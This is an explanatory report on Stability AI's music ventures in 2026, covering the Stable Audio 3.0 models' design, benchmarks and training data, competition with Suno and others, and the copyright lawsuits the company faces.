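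Universal and Warner have promised to respect artistic control, but have not said who would own music made with the AI tools. US copyright protects only human authorship, so a track made entirely by a model may belong to nobody, which would be a serious problem for a label. If a musician writes and records a song with some help from a model, copyright can still protect the human contribution. The contract could give the rights in that contribution to the musician or the label, and could stop the AI company from claiming a share or training on the session.

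Deleting the training files when the licence ends would not undo the training, because the model's parameters have already changed. The reliable way to remove the influence of particular recordings is to train a new model without them. A licence could require that, let Stability AI keep using the old model for a fee, or only bar it from training new ones.

Axios reported that Suno, which settled with Warner in 2025, agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) confirms that Suno will retire its previous models. Suno can retire them because people use them through its own service.

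Three of the four models in the Stable Audio 3.0 family are free to download, and the fourth is a paid model that runs in the cloud, according to SiliconANGLE. Stability AI could withdraw the cloud model, but it cannot make people delete copies of an open-weight model they have already downloaded. A label that let Stability AI train an open-weight model on its catalogue could not fully reverse that decision, even if the contract had an end date. If Universal or Warner does grant a training licence, it will probably insist that the resulting model stay on Stability AI's servers.

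## What is the money meant to build, and what was the music model trained on?

Stability AI plans to use the new money to develop products including music tools that run on Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four models that make instrumental music and sound effects. It released the models on 20 May 2026, three months before it announced the round, so the labels bought shares in a company that already had a working music generator. The documented training recordings came from a production music library and a sound-sharing website, not from Universal, Sony or Warner.

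### The four models

The table is based on Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. A model with more parameters can usually produce better results, but it needs more memory and computing power.

| Model | Output | Longest track | Parameters | Free to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Music | 2 minutes | 459 million | Yes |
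| Small SFX | Sound effects | 2 minutes | 459 million | Yes |
| Medium | Both | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 1.4 billion | Yes |
| Large | Both | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 2.7 billion | No |

Customers can use Large online through Stability AI or its partner fal.ai, or buy an enterprise licence to run the model on their own servers. Under the free licence for the other three, users own what they generate and may sell it. An organisation with more than $1 million in annual recurring revenue needs the enterprise licence for commercial use. That licence includes indemnification, a promise to cover certain costs if someone sues the customer.

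### From a prompt to six minutes of audio

*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two main parts. An autoencoder compresses audio and can turn the compressed version back into sound. A second network generates new music in that compressed form. Parker here is the researcher Julian Parker, not Sean Parker, the company's executive chairman.

Compression is necessary because raw audio is so long. The models work at 44,100 samples a second, the rate used on CDs, so a 380-second track has 16,758,000 samples in each stereo channel. The generating network is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. A transformer compares every position in a sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length and would be impractical for nearly 17 million positions.

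The autoencoder first groups the samples into patches of 256, then condenses every 16 patches into one position. Each position covers 256 × 16 = 4,096 samples, or about a tenth of a second, so a track of 16,758,000 samples has about 4,090 positions to generate. Earlier autoencoders mostly compressed audio by a factor of 1,024 to 2,048, which would leave about 8,200 to 16,400 positions for the same track.

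The autoencoder shortens the audio 4,096-fold in time but shrinks the amount of data only 32-fold, because each position holds 256 numbers in place of 8,192 (4,096 samples in each of two channels). The smaller reduction in data makes it more plausible that the result can still sound good. During training, the team compared the rebuilt audio with the original at several levels of detail. It also trained the autoencoder so that very simple predictors could read the harmony and the left-right balance from the compressed version. This encourages the autoencoder to store musical features in an orderly way, which should make generation easier.

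The team trained the second network with flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method described earlier. It takes a compressed recording, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean recording, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and a text description, and predicts the direction from recording to noise, ε − x₀. Suppose one number in the recording is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 0.5, and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 gives 2, the original value. The network isn't given the clean value, so it must estimate the direction from the surrounding audio and the text.

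The software makes a new track by starting with noise and moving it towards clean audio in small steps. The basic model took 50 steps in the team's tests. A frozen text model called T5Gemma turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide every step, and the network also receives the requested length.

Two further stages of training cut the number of steps. In the first, called distillation, the team trained a copy of the network to jump straight from any point on the original's path to the finished result. The training penalised the squared error, which pushes the copy towards an average when several results are possible. If a cymbal hit could plausibly come slightly earlier or later, the average is a faint smear across both moments. The copy was fast, but its output lacked fine detail.

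The team then used adversarial post-training to restore the detail. It paired each generated track with a real recording that had the same text prompt, and trained another network, the discriminator, to score the real one higher. It trained the generator to make its own track score higher instead. The team also gave the discriminator real recordings with the wrong prompts, so that it had to judge the match with the text as well as the sound quality.

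The finished model can generate a track in one step, but it works better with eight. At each step it estimates the whole track, and the software then adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise so the model can correct early mistakes in its next estimate. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, Medium generated a two-minute track in 0.78 seconds using eight steps, while the 50-step version took 3.87 seconds. A full-length track of 380 seconds took 1.31 seconds to generate.

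The speed matters most on a musician's own computer. Small generated two minutes of music in 5.92 seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Pro. Medium needs about 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs have. The previous version, Stable Audio 2.5, always computed 190 seconds of audio, even for a short clip. The new models compute only the requested length plus a few seconds of silence.

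### Editing and fine-tuning

A producer who likes most of a track can replace the rest by inpainting, in which the model fills a gap in existing audio. Suppose the section between 60 and 75 seconds is weak. The software compresses the whole track, blanks out those 15 seconds and gives the model what remains, along with a map of which parts to keep. The model generates the missing part to fit the music on both sides. It can also fill several gaps at once or continue a recording past its end.

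In 80% of training examples, the model had to generate the whole recording. In another 10% it had to fill between one and ten gaps, and in the last 10% it had to continue from an opening. Filling gaps and continuing recordings required no extra labels, because part of any recording can be hidden and then used as the correct answer. By contrast, an editing model that follows commands such as "remove the guitar" usually needs training data with the instruments on separate tracks.

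Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller collection. Stability AI supports a low-compute method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. One 1,536-by-1,536 grid of parameters in Medium has about 2.36 million values. A typical LoRA add-on for it might consist of two 1,536-by-16 grids with 49,152 values in total, about 2% as many. The user can store the add-on separately and remove it later.

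On its *Stable Audio 3.0* product page, Stability AI offers to customise the models on a client's own library, with help from its researchers. A games studio could use this to get new music in the style of its existing soundtrack. A label could do the same, fine-tuning Medium on its own servers with recordings it owns, without giving them to Stability AI or adding them to the model everyone downloads. None of the majors has said it is doing this, but it would fit the partnerships Universal and Warner have announced.

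### How good is the music?

Evans and colleagues tested the music models on 424 written descriptions of instrumental tracks from the Song Describer Dataset, a public collection. They compared the models with Stable Audio 2.5 and two open-weight models from other developers, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2. Fourteen people also took part in a listening test.

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), one of the automatic measures, uses a separate network to convert each clip into numbers, then calculates how far the generated clips as a group are from real recordings. Lower scores are better. The table below shows the results for two-minute tracks, with listeners' average ratings in the last three columns.

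| Model | FAD | Sound quality | Match to prompt | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 0.293 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.193 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.106 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small | 0.145 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | 0.107 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | 0.101 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 |

Medium and Large clearly beat the two outside models. Their advantage over Stable Audio 2.5, Stability AI's previous version, is less consistent. Listeners found them more musical, but Large followed prompts less closely than 2.5 did, and the FAD figures are almost the same. With only 14 listeners, and a spread of nearly a point in many of the ratings, a difference of 0.25 between two models means little. It is also unclear whether Large is better than Medium, which anyone can download.

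The choice of competitors also helped Stable Audio. ACE-Step and DiffRhythm can generate songs with vocals, which Stable Audio cannot, and the team tested them only on instrumentals. That was fair for this task but left out vocals, which many users want. The team did not test Suno, ElevenLabs or Google's Lyria, the commercial products Stability AI has to compete with, so the results do not show whether a musician would prefer Stable Audio to any of them.

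The tests support the eight-step method. Medium's FAD fell from 0.143 with the basic 50-step model to 0.107 with eight steps after the extra training, but worsened to 0.258 with a single step. Inpainting worked better on the larger models. When the team replaced between 2% and 20% of a track, FAD was 0.046 with Medium and 0.100 with Small, whose transitions were audibly less smooth. Continuing a track from a short opening was harder, with a FAD of 0.074 for Medium.

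Long tracks remain a weakness. The CLAP score, a second automatic measure, estimates how well the music matches the text, and higher is better. Medium's score fell from 0.390 at two minutes to 0.275 at 6 minutes 20 seconds. Evans and colleagues suggest this is because most of the long recordings in the training data were ambient or classical. A user who asks for six minutes of techno may therefore get something closer to ambient music.

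The team tested sound effects against 393 BBC recordings of up to five seconds. Large had a FAD of 0.358 (lower is better), compared with 0.580 for Woosh Flow, the best outside model. Listeners' ratings of sound quality were closer, at 3.65 for Medium, 3.60 for Large and 3.45 for Woosh Flow.

### The 1.28 million training recordings

Stability AI's model card for *Stable Audio 3 Medium*, a standard information sheet for people who download the model, lists 1,278,902 recordings in the training set. Of these, 806,284 (63%) came under licence from AudioSparx and 472,618 from Freesound. AudioSparx is a production library that supplies music and effects for uses such as films and advertisements, and Freesound is a website where people upload sounds for others to use.

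The Freesound recordings carry Creative Commons licences, standard permissions that creators grant to everyone. The set includes 266,324 recordings under CC-0, in which creators give up their rights as far as the law allows, and 194,840 under CC-BY, which requires credit. Another 11,454 carry Sampling+, an older licence for reusing parts of recordings. "Fully licensed" therefore covers both a commercial deal with one library and general permissions from many uploaders who may never have heard of Stability AI.

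People sometimes upload music they don't own, so the team filtered the Freesound recordings. An automatic tagger flagged any with signs of music lasting at least 30 seconds. The team sent those to an unnamed content detection company and removed everything the company identified as copyrighted. This should catch most complete commercial songs, but it could miss excerpts shorter than 30 seconds or obscure recordings the company didn't know.

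The team did not describe a similar check for the AudioSparx recordings. It relied on the library's right to license them, which one musician disputes in a lawsuit against both companies.

The team paired all this material with text. AudioSparx supplies descriptions, moods, instruments and tempo in beats per minute, and the team built training prompts from random selections of these. For Freesound, it used a language model to rewrite some of the uploaders' captions. Medium and Large trained on both collections. For the Small models, the team found that sound effects made the music less coherent, so it separated music and effects in the final stages of training, using only AudioSparx for music and a better-quality part of Freesound for effects.

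The majors' catalogues do not appear in this account. Stability AI was using AudioSparx's library before it made deals with the majors. The first Stable Audio, released in 2023, used more than 800,000 files from that library, according to MusicRadar, and Universal's partnership came two years later. The labels therefore invested in a company that had built its music models without their recordings and could keep selling those models without a new licence from any of the three.

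Nothing suggests that a later model has changed this. In early December 2026, Stability AI's home page still presented the August funding as the latest news and promoted the Stable Audio beta launched the same month. A model trained on a major label's catalogue would be a much bigger announcement than either. The company has not released one, though it could be training one privately.

The only hint of a newer release is a French report by 24matins, which said in October that Stability AI had launched "three new audio models" and an AI music editor since the August investment. The models are almost certainly those from May. There were four, but three are free to download, and Evans and colleagues also count three because they treat the two Small versions as one. The editor is probably the web product that Stability AI introduced in August. 24matins seems to have dated these launches after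 the funding round, but they all came before it.

### The plugin and the web studio

Most professional producers work in a digital audio workstation (DAW), software for recording, arranging and mixing music. A generator on a separate website interrupts that work, because the producer has to export the result, import it and often adjust the tempo. In August, Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio* announced a plugin that generates audio directly on a track in DAWs such as Logic Pro and Ableton Live. It can follow the session's tempo, produce anything from a short section to six minutes of audio, and keep several takes for comparison. At launch it worked only on Macs.

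The company announced a new version of StableAudio.com at the same time. Users can ask in ordinary language for changes such as less bass or a later build-up, or upload audio and have the model turn it into another genre. They can then adjust the volume and effects on separate tracks and export the result. Both products were early test versions, and Stability AI warned that some features were experimental.

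*Stable Audio Plugin*, the music school Dubspot's look at the launch, found that the web version had four tracks and that exporting instruments as separate files was still experimental. It called the product a "sketchbook" rather than a digital audio workstation. That seems a reasonable description of how musicians might use it at first. A composer could try five versions of a string part in a few minutes, then record the best one with real players.

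The planned update for humming and beatboxing would help people who can sing an idea but struggle to describe it. In 2024, Stable Audio 2.0 could already turn beatboxing into a hip-hop beat and use scat singing to shape a drum part, according to MusicRadar's *Stability AI's music generator can now edit and transform your samples*. Suno had also let users start a track by humming, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno upgrades AI song editor* reported.

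The new version will have to follow the user's performance more reliably to be very useful. Evans and colleagues left out controls that guide the music from moment to moment, but noted that developers could add them later by fine-tuning. The humming feature may be one such addition, though Stability AI has not explained how it will work.

### Can Stability AI catch up with its rivals?

Stability AI said at the launch of Stable Audio 3.0 that artist-friendly AI would succeed only if licensed products were better to use than unlicensed ones. That is a hard standard for a company its size to meet. Customers may value legal safety, but few will accept worse music or slower software to get it.

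Suno is much larger. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). The round was more than five times the size of Stability AI's. Suno's valuation is about eleven times Forge's estimate for Stability AI, which also makes image, video and 3D models.

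By late November Suno had more than 2 million paying users and was on course for $300 million in yearly revenue, or roughly $150 per paying user, according to 中财网's *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. According to the same report, Suno accounts for 93% of the AI-generated music on streaming services. Music Business Worldwide had published the same revenue and user numbers in May, so the November report may have repeated old figures, and Suno could have grown since.

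Stability AI has not published comparable figures for Stable Audio. Even if the company's total revenue were now five times what it was in early 2024, it would be less than $100 million a year. At Suno's average of $150 per user, Stable Audio would need about 500,000 paying subscribers to bring in $76 million a year.

Suno and Stability AI do not have quite the same customers. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, reports that Amy Wu Martin, whose firm Menlo Ventures has invested in Suno, sees Suno's real business as people making music for themselves. Stability AI wants to sell to professionals, who are fewer but may pay more. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, describes people using Suno for birthday songs and hospice tributes, and questions whether such uses can support a lasting business worth billions.

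But Suno is moving into professional tools too. On 14 August, shortly before Stability AI's plugin appeared, it launched Studio 2.0, an upgrade of its browser-based DAW. The most important addition was support for MIDI, a format that stores notes and timing instead of sound, as IT之家's *AI编曲控制台Suno Studio 2.0发布* (2026) reported. A producer can correct one wrong note in a MIDI part without regenerating the whole passage. In October the company improved how Studio detects the first beat in a bar and added a quick way to stretch a clip to fit the tempo, according to Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026). These changes are small, but they are the kind that people who edit music every day ask for.

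Stability AI's claim to be the licensed alternative has also weakened. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno developed its v6 models, launched in September, with Warner, the record company BMG and the distributor Believe. Suno now has a model trained on a major label's recordings, while Stability AI does not, even though all three majors are shareholders. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, so it cannot offer customers the same legal certainty, though this may not matter to musicians who care mainly about the sound.

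Other companies also offer licensed music generation. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, launched a music service in August 2025 with licences from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. ElevenLabs was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $33 billion, and its annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026). Most of its business is outside music, and it can use that income to pay for music research. Adobe released music and sound-effects generators to the public on 20 August, according to TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly's new AI music tool is way better than I expected*. Adobe already sells software to many of the designers and video editors who might otherwise buy music from Stability AI.

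Spotify plans to launch a tool in early 2027 that lets fans make AI covers and remixes, and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Spotify had 293 million paying subscribers in the first quarter of 2026, and Stability AI has no comparable audience to sell to. If 1% of Spotify's subscribers paid $4 a month, the tool would bring in about $141 million a year before Spotify paid the labels and songwriters.

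Stable Audio's clearest advantages are in uses that a consumer website serves badly. A game developer can run Small on a player's device without an internet connection, a film studio can keep unreleased music on its own servers, and a company with a large sound library can fine-tune a model on it. These customers are also more likely to care about indemnification. Track length is not much of an advantage because Suno's v5 could already generate eight minutes. Stable Audio also still cannot generate singing.

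The free models let developers build on Stable Audio and could make it a standard, as happened with Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion's popularity did not cover the company's costs. A small studio can use Medium for free, and the tests give it little reason to pay for Large. The company's income from music therefore depends on larger customers, its website and paid services, which may be why it plans to spend part of the new money on its services arm.

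### Julian Parker's move to Spotify

Julian Parker, one of the people behind the models, left Stability AI for Spotify to work on what Spotify calls "artist-first AI". He confirmed the move on 22 May, two days after the models' launch, and said he had waited for the release before announcing it. He had spent a little over two years at Stability AI and worked on the autoencoder and every main version of Stable Audio from 2.0 onwards, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI’s Julian Parker, a key researcher behind Stable Audio*. Spotify and Universal had revealed their deal for the covers and remixes tool the day before his announcement.

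Parker's departure is a loss for a small research group, but the group can continue without him. The paper has six other authors, whom he thanked as the colleagues he was leaving behind. Spotify could already learn how Stable Audio 3.0 works from its public design, but hiring Parker gave it his judgement about what to try next.

Around the same time, Stability AI hired Ethan Kaplan to lead its products for professional musicians. He had been chief digital officer at the guitar maker Fender and at Universal Audio, a recording equipment maker unrelated to Universal Music. His experience suits Stability AI, which now has to turn a research model into software that musicians will use for hours at a time.

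### Akkaraju's one-year forecast

On 29 September 2026, at a conference in Los Angeles, Akkaraju predicted that the company's AI tools would be essential to making all music within a year (Cheng 2026, *Stability AI CEO*). He also called it "incomprehensible" to build tools for creators without involving them. The forecast runs until the end of September 2027, but taken literally, it is very unlikely to come true. Many people will still record songs with just a guitar and a microphone, and those who want AI can choose from several larger companies.

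It is more plausible that many producers will routinely use some AI tool to sketch ideas, repair recordings or fill gaps. That could happen without Stability AI, which was still inviting people to try the beta of its own product in early December.

Not all makers of established music software seem to think AI is essential. In November Ableton released a public test version of Live 13, one of the two programs that Stability AI names as compatible with its plugin. It adds a drum synthesiser, a step sequencer and new effects. Kirn (2026), in *Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, wrote that there was "no mention of AI" and expected this to please some readers. Ableton is not offering its own generator, which leaves room for Stability AI's plugin, but Stability AI will also have to persuade musicians who are happy without one.

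## Which copyright suits does Stability AI still face?

Stability AI still faces three copyright suits in the United States and an appeal in Britain, all over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It has won the only known copyright suit over its music model.

### Anders Manga and the ten-year-old licence

In December 2025, Jerry Anders, a musician who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and AudioSparx in a federal court in North Carolina without a lawyer. AudioSparx is the library that supplied most of Stable Audio's training recordings. Manga alleged that he had ended his dealings with AudioSparx and opted out of its training deal with Stability AI earlier that year, according to *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks copyright suits against AI companies. A lawyer had asked both companies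 on his behalf to remove his music from the training data, but Manga said they kept using it.

AudioSparx argued that Manga had already given permission in an agreement about ten years old. The agreement gave AudioSparx a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license Manga's works "for all types of commercial and consumer uses", so it could pass Manga's permission on to Stability AI. The judge accepted this defence and dismissed the claim on 23 March 2026. Manga asked him to reconsider, and he refused on 6 May (*Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corp*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026).

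Manga argued that other clauses narrowed this right, but the judge found them consistent with it. The agreement automatically included new artists in outside distribution deals and gave them ten days to opt out. After that, they could leave only if AudioSparx agreed.

Manga also produced public statements suggesting that artists could choose whether to take part in the AI training. The judge held them irrelevant to the copyright claim because nothing showed that they had changed the contract. Manga would normally have had 30 days to appeal, and there is no sign that he did.

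### Does an old licence cover a new use?

Probably nobody negotiating a music library agreement in the mid-2010s had Stable Audio in mind. The argument that these agreements cover it anyway is that people who sign away "all types" of uses accept that some will be new. Otherwise, every new format would reopen old contracts, and a library could never be sure what it had the right to sell.

The opposing argument is that nobody can set a fair price for a use they cannot imagine. Earlier new formats, such as streaming, still delivered the musician's own track to a listener, whereas in training a developer uses the track to build a product that may compete with the musician. Manga seems to have earned less than $100 in royalties over the ten years, so it is hard to argue that the price included his music's value as training data.

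American courts have usually decided such disputes on the wording of the contract. In 1988, an appeals court held that a licence to televise a film containing a song did not cover videocassettes. In 1998, another held that Stravinsky's 1939 licence for Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture was broad enough to include home video. Manga's agreement was even broader than Disney's, so the result is unsurprising.

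The ruling may not help Stability AI much elsewhere. It does not bind other courts, and Manga had no lawyer to test the argument. A library agreement limited to film and television could easily lead to a different result. But AudioSparx's terms look like standard ones, since they refer to "new artists" in general. If so, the same reasoning would protect a large part of Stable Audio's training set. Record companies that hold recordings under old, broadly worded licences could also use it to license those recordings for AI training without asking the artists.

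AudioSparx then asked for $52,152 in legal fees. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina denied the request in a separate order on 6 May. The judge called Manga's arguments about the contract coherent but mistaken, and said the defendants might be partly responsible for the confusion over opting in or out. The case is awkward for Stability AI, which advertises its music models as fully licensed. That description held up in court, but a musician may not expect "licensed" to include a recording whose creator has asked the company to remove it.

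### The illustrators' class action

Three visual artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* on 13 January 2023 (Williams, 2024). By August 2024 there were ten plaintiffs, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, and they hoped to represent many others in a class action, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024). They are also suing Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, which they say used Stable Diffusion in their own products.

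Part of the artists' claim concerns the copying needed for training. They allege that Stability AI and Runway trained Stable Diffusion on images collected through LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion entries. The dataset contains only links to the images. According to the court's August 2024 order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, the artists argue that anyone training on it must therefore first download, and so copy, the images.

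The artists also argue that the finished model contains their work in some form, so distributing the model amounts to distributing the art. This matters more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on a company's servers. Judge William Orrick allowed both arguments to proceed, but said the second depended on whether the model really contains the works. He left that question for summary judgment, when a judge can decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are undisputed.

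Orrick had set the trial for 8 September 2026, but it did not take place then. By early 2026, the summary judgment hearing was due in November, after the original trial date. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that Andersen asked for more time and Orrick moved the hearing to 17 February 2027. There is no public sign of a settlement or a new trial date.

### Is a trained model a copy?

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States in 2023. During the British trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Tobitt (2025). The High Court therefore never decided whether training without a licence infringes British copyright.

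Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing goods that someone else may have made. The usual example is a shop that knowingly imports pirated DVDs. Getty argued that Stability AI had done something similar by offering Stable Diffusion for download in Britain.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case, Getty had to show that Stability AI had imported or otherwise dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that the company knew or had reason to believe this. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an article, but she found that the model was not an infringing copy, so Getty's claim failed.

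British law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because Stability AI had to copy photographs to make it. The judge rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Training on the photographs had changed the model's weights (its parameters), but by the end of the process the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

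On the judge's reasoning, Stable Diffusion is like a new piece that a composition student writes after illegally photocopying and studying 100 scores. The photocopies infringe copyright, but the new piece isn't a copy of the scores unless it reproduces a substantial part of one. The comparison is less convincing if a model has memorised some training examples well enough to reproduce them.

The law firm Burges Salmon says Getty did not argue in the High Court that Stable Diffusion stored copies of Getty's pictures. The judge could therefore reject Getty's broad claim without hearing a full dispute about whether the model had memorised them. A copyright owner who could show that a model reproduced particular photographs would have a stronger case.

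The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that British copyright law doesn't cover training a model abroad. If the ruling stands, a record label would struggle to use that law against a foreign music generator just because people in Britain can download it. The label could still sue over a particular track that was too close to one of its songs.

### Getty's appeal and its American case

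Getty won a small part of the British case. The judge found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion infringed its trade marks by producing images with imitations of its watermark. The finding covers only versions 1.x and 2.x, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reported that in December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. Stability AI could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission.

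Getty's appeal depends on whether a model must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy of it. The court was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. There was no sign of a decision by early December. If Getty wins, copyright owners could sue in Britain over models trained elsewhere.

Each side had spent more than £7 million (roughly $9 million) on the British case by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). That is about an eighth of what Stability AI raised in its Series B. The losing side in an English case usually pays part of the winner's costs, so Stability AI may recover some of the money if it also wins the appeal.

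The American case could cost much more. Getty accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty first sued in Delaware. In August 2025 it moved the case to California, where Stability AI accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Stability AI asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims, but did not challenge the main one, copyright infringement, at that stage. On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson dismissed only one claim in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*.

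That claim concerned the distorted watermarks, which Getty called false copyright information. Thompson found that Getty had plausibly alleged that Stability AI knew about them, but not that Stability AI intended them to cause or hide infringement. Getty's complaint seemed to describe them as accidents of training. She gave Getty two weeks to amend the claim. The trade mark claims survived, though at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

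The court set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for private mediation and scheduled a jury trial for January and February 2028, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The result of the mediation is not public. The labels may therefore own their shares for well over a year before a jury hears the case.

EVOX Productions brought the newest image suit, accusing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Stability AI's October motion in that case asks the judge to rule on fair use before the two sides exchange evidence, which is bolder than its approach to Getty. Courts are often reluctant to rule that early because fair use usually depends on disputed facts, such as the effect on the market.

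### What could the labels lose?

If Stability AI loses, it would pay the damages. Shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts, so the labels could lose their investment but would not have to contribute more.

US copyright law lets an owner who registered a work in time choose statutory damages, a sum set by the court or jury without proof of the actual loss. Damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the $750 minimum, damages for 100,000 separate car photographs would total $75 million, almost the size of the Series B. For 12 million Getty photographs, they would total $9 billion.

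Real awards would probably be much smaller. Many of the photographs may not qualify, and a court can count a whole collection as one work. Defendants could also share the cost in the EVOX and Andersen cases. But Stability AI could not survive a judgment near the largest of these figures. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in 2025 in a case over pirated books, about three times Forge's estimate of Stability AI's value. In their own suit against Anthropic, the publishing arms of Sony and Warner argue that $1.5 billion was not enough to deter a company of its size (quoted in Hon, 2026).

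A liquidation preference, if the labels have one, would not protect them from a large award, because creditors, including anyone who has won damages, are paid before shareholders. In the earlier example, the labels invested a hypothetical $30 million and recovered all of it when Stability AI sold for $200 million. If the company first had to pay $150 million in damages, only $50 million would be left for shareholders, and the labels would get back about $9.5 million.

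A lawsuit can lower the value of the labels' shares long before a verdict. Defending it uses up money that could have gone into products, and the suit may put off customers or future investors. A court could also order Stability AI to stop distributing an image model. These suits were already public when the labels bought their shares, so the price probably reflected some of this risk.

### What if Stability AI wins on fair use?

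The labels could also be worse off if Stability AI wins. This is an inference from the legal arguments, and none of the three is known to have said so publicly.

The RIAA (2026), the labels' American trade body, filed a brief on fair use supporting music publishers who are suing Anthropic. It argued that AI companies' output can replace the works they trained on, and that unlicensed training harms an existing market for licences. The second argument has to overcome the objection that it is circular, because an owner can always claim to have lost a licence fee but was entitled to that fee only if the use was not fair. The RIAA answers that companies already buy licences to train on music, so the lost income is real.

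A fair-use ruling for Stability AI could help companies that train on music without permission, but how much would depend on the judge's reasoning. In two 2025 rulings on AI companies' use of books, the judges disagreed about whether competition from new, non-infringing AI works counts as market harm, as Fenwick explains. If a judge ruled for Stability AI because such competition doesn't count, that would undermine one of the RIAA's main arguments. If the reason was instead that nobody was selling training licences for car photographs, the ruling would do the labels little harm. They could point to Stability AI's own music licences as evidence that their market is different.

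A trial judge's ruling would not bind the judges in the labels' cases. An appeals court decision would matter more, and one from the Ninth Circuit would bind the federal courts in California, where Universal's publishing arm has been suing Anthropic. But that case and Universal's suit against Suno were both scheduled to reach the fair-use question before *Andersen*, so the labels' cases may shape the law first. The September 2026 ruling for Thomson Reuters is also of limited help to the labels. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

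The labels probably have more money at stake as copyright owners than as shareholders. Together they invested less than $76 million, while the law on AI training affects the value of all their catalogues. They would probably prefer a strong ruling against unlicensed training even if it made their shares worthless. A settlement that Stability AI could afford would suit them better, because the company could stay in business without a court approving its fair-use defence.

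## Why do the labels sue some AI music companies and back others?

The majors mostly sue AI companies that trained on their music without permission, and license to or invest in companies that accept their terms. A company can move from one group to the other. Suno and Udio have each settled with some of the majors while still fighting the rest. Stability AI trained Stable Audio on a production library and Freesound, so the majors had no obvious reason to sue it over music.

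Lofai Lo, Warner's president for Asia-Pacific, presented lawsuits and licences as parts of one policy at a conference on 2 December 2026. Lo called for licensing models and legislation, and added that "if there are bad players, we need to find legal solutions" (Ang, 2026, *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI*). Lawsuits also make licences more valuable by making unlicensed training riskier, and each licence strengthens the labels' argument that unlicensed training costs them income and so is not fair use.

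### From lawsuits to licences

In June 2024 the three majors sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. Both start-ups let people generate a finished song with vocals from a short description, and neither had a licence from the majors. In its legal response that year, Suno said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the labels' own, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

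Universal was the first to settle. On 29 October 2025 it dropped its claims against Udio in return for a payment and licensed its recordings and compositions to the company. Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) did not give the size of the payment in their joint release, but said Udio would launch a new subscription service in 2026 with a model trained on licensed music.

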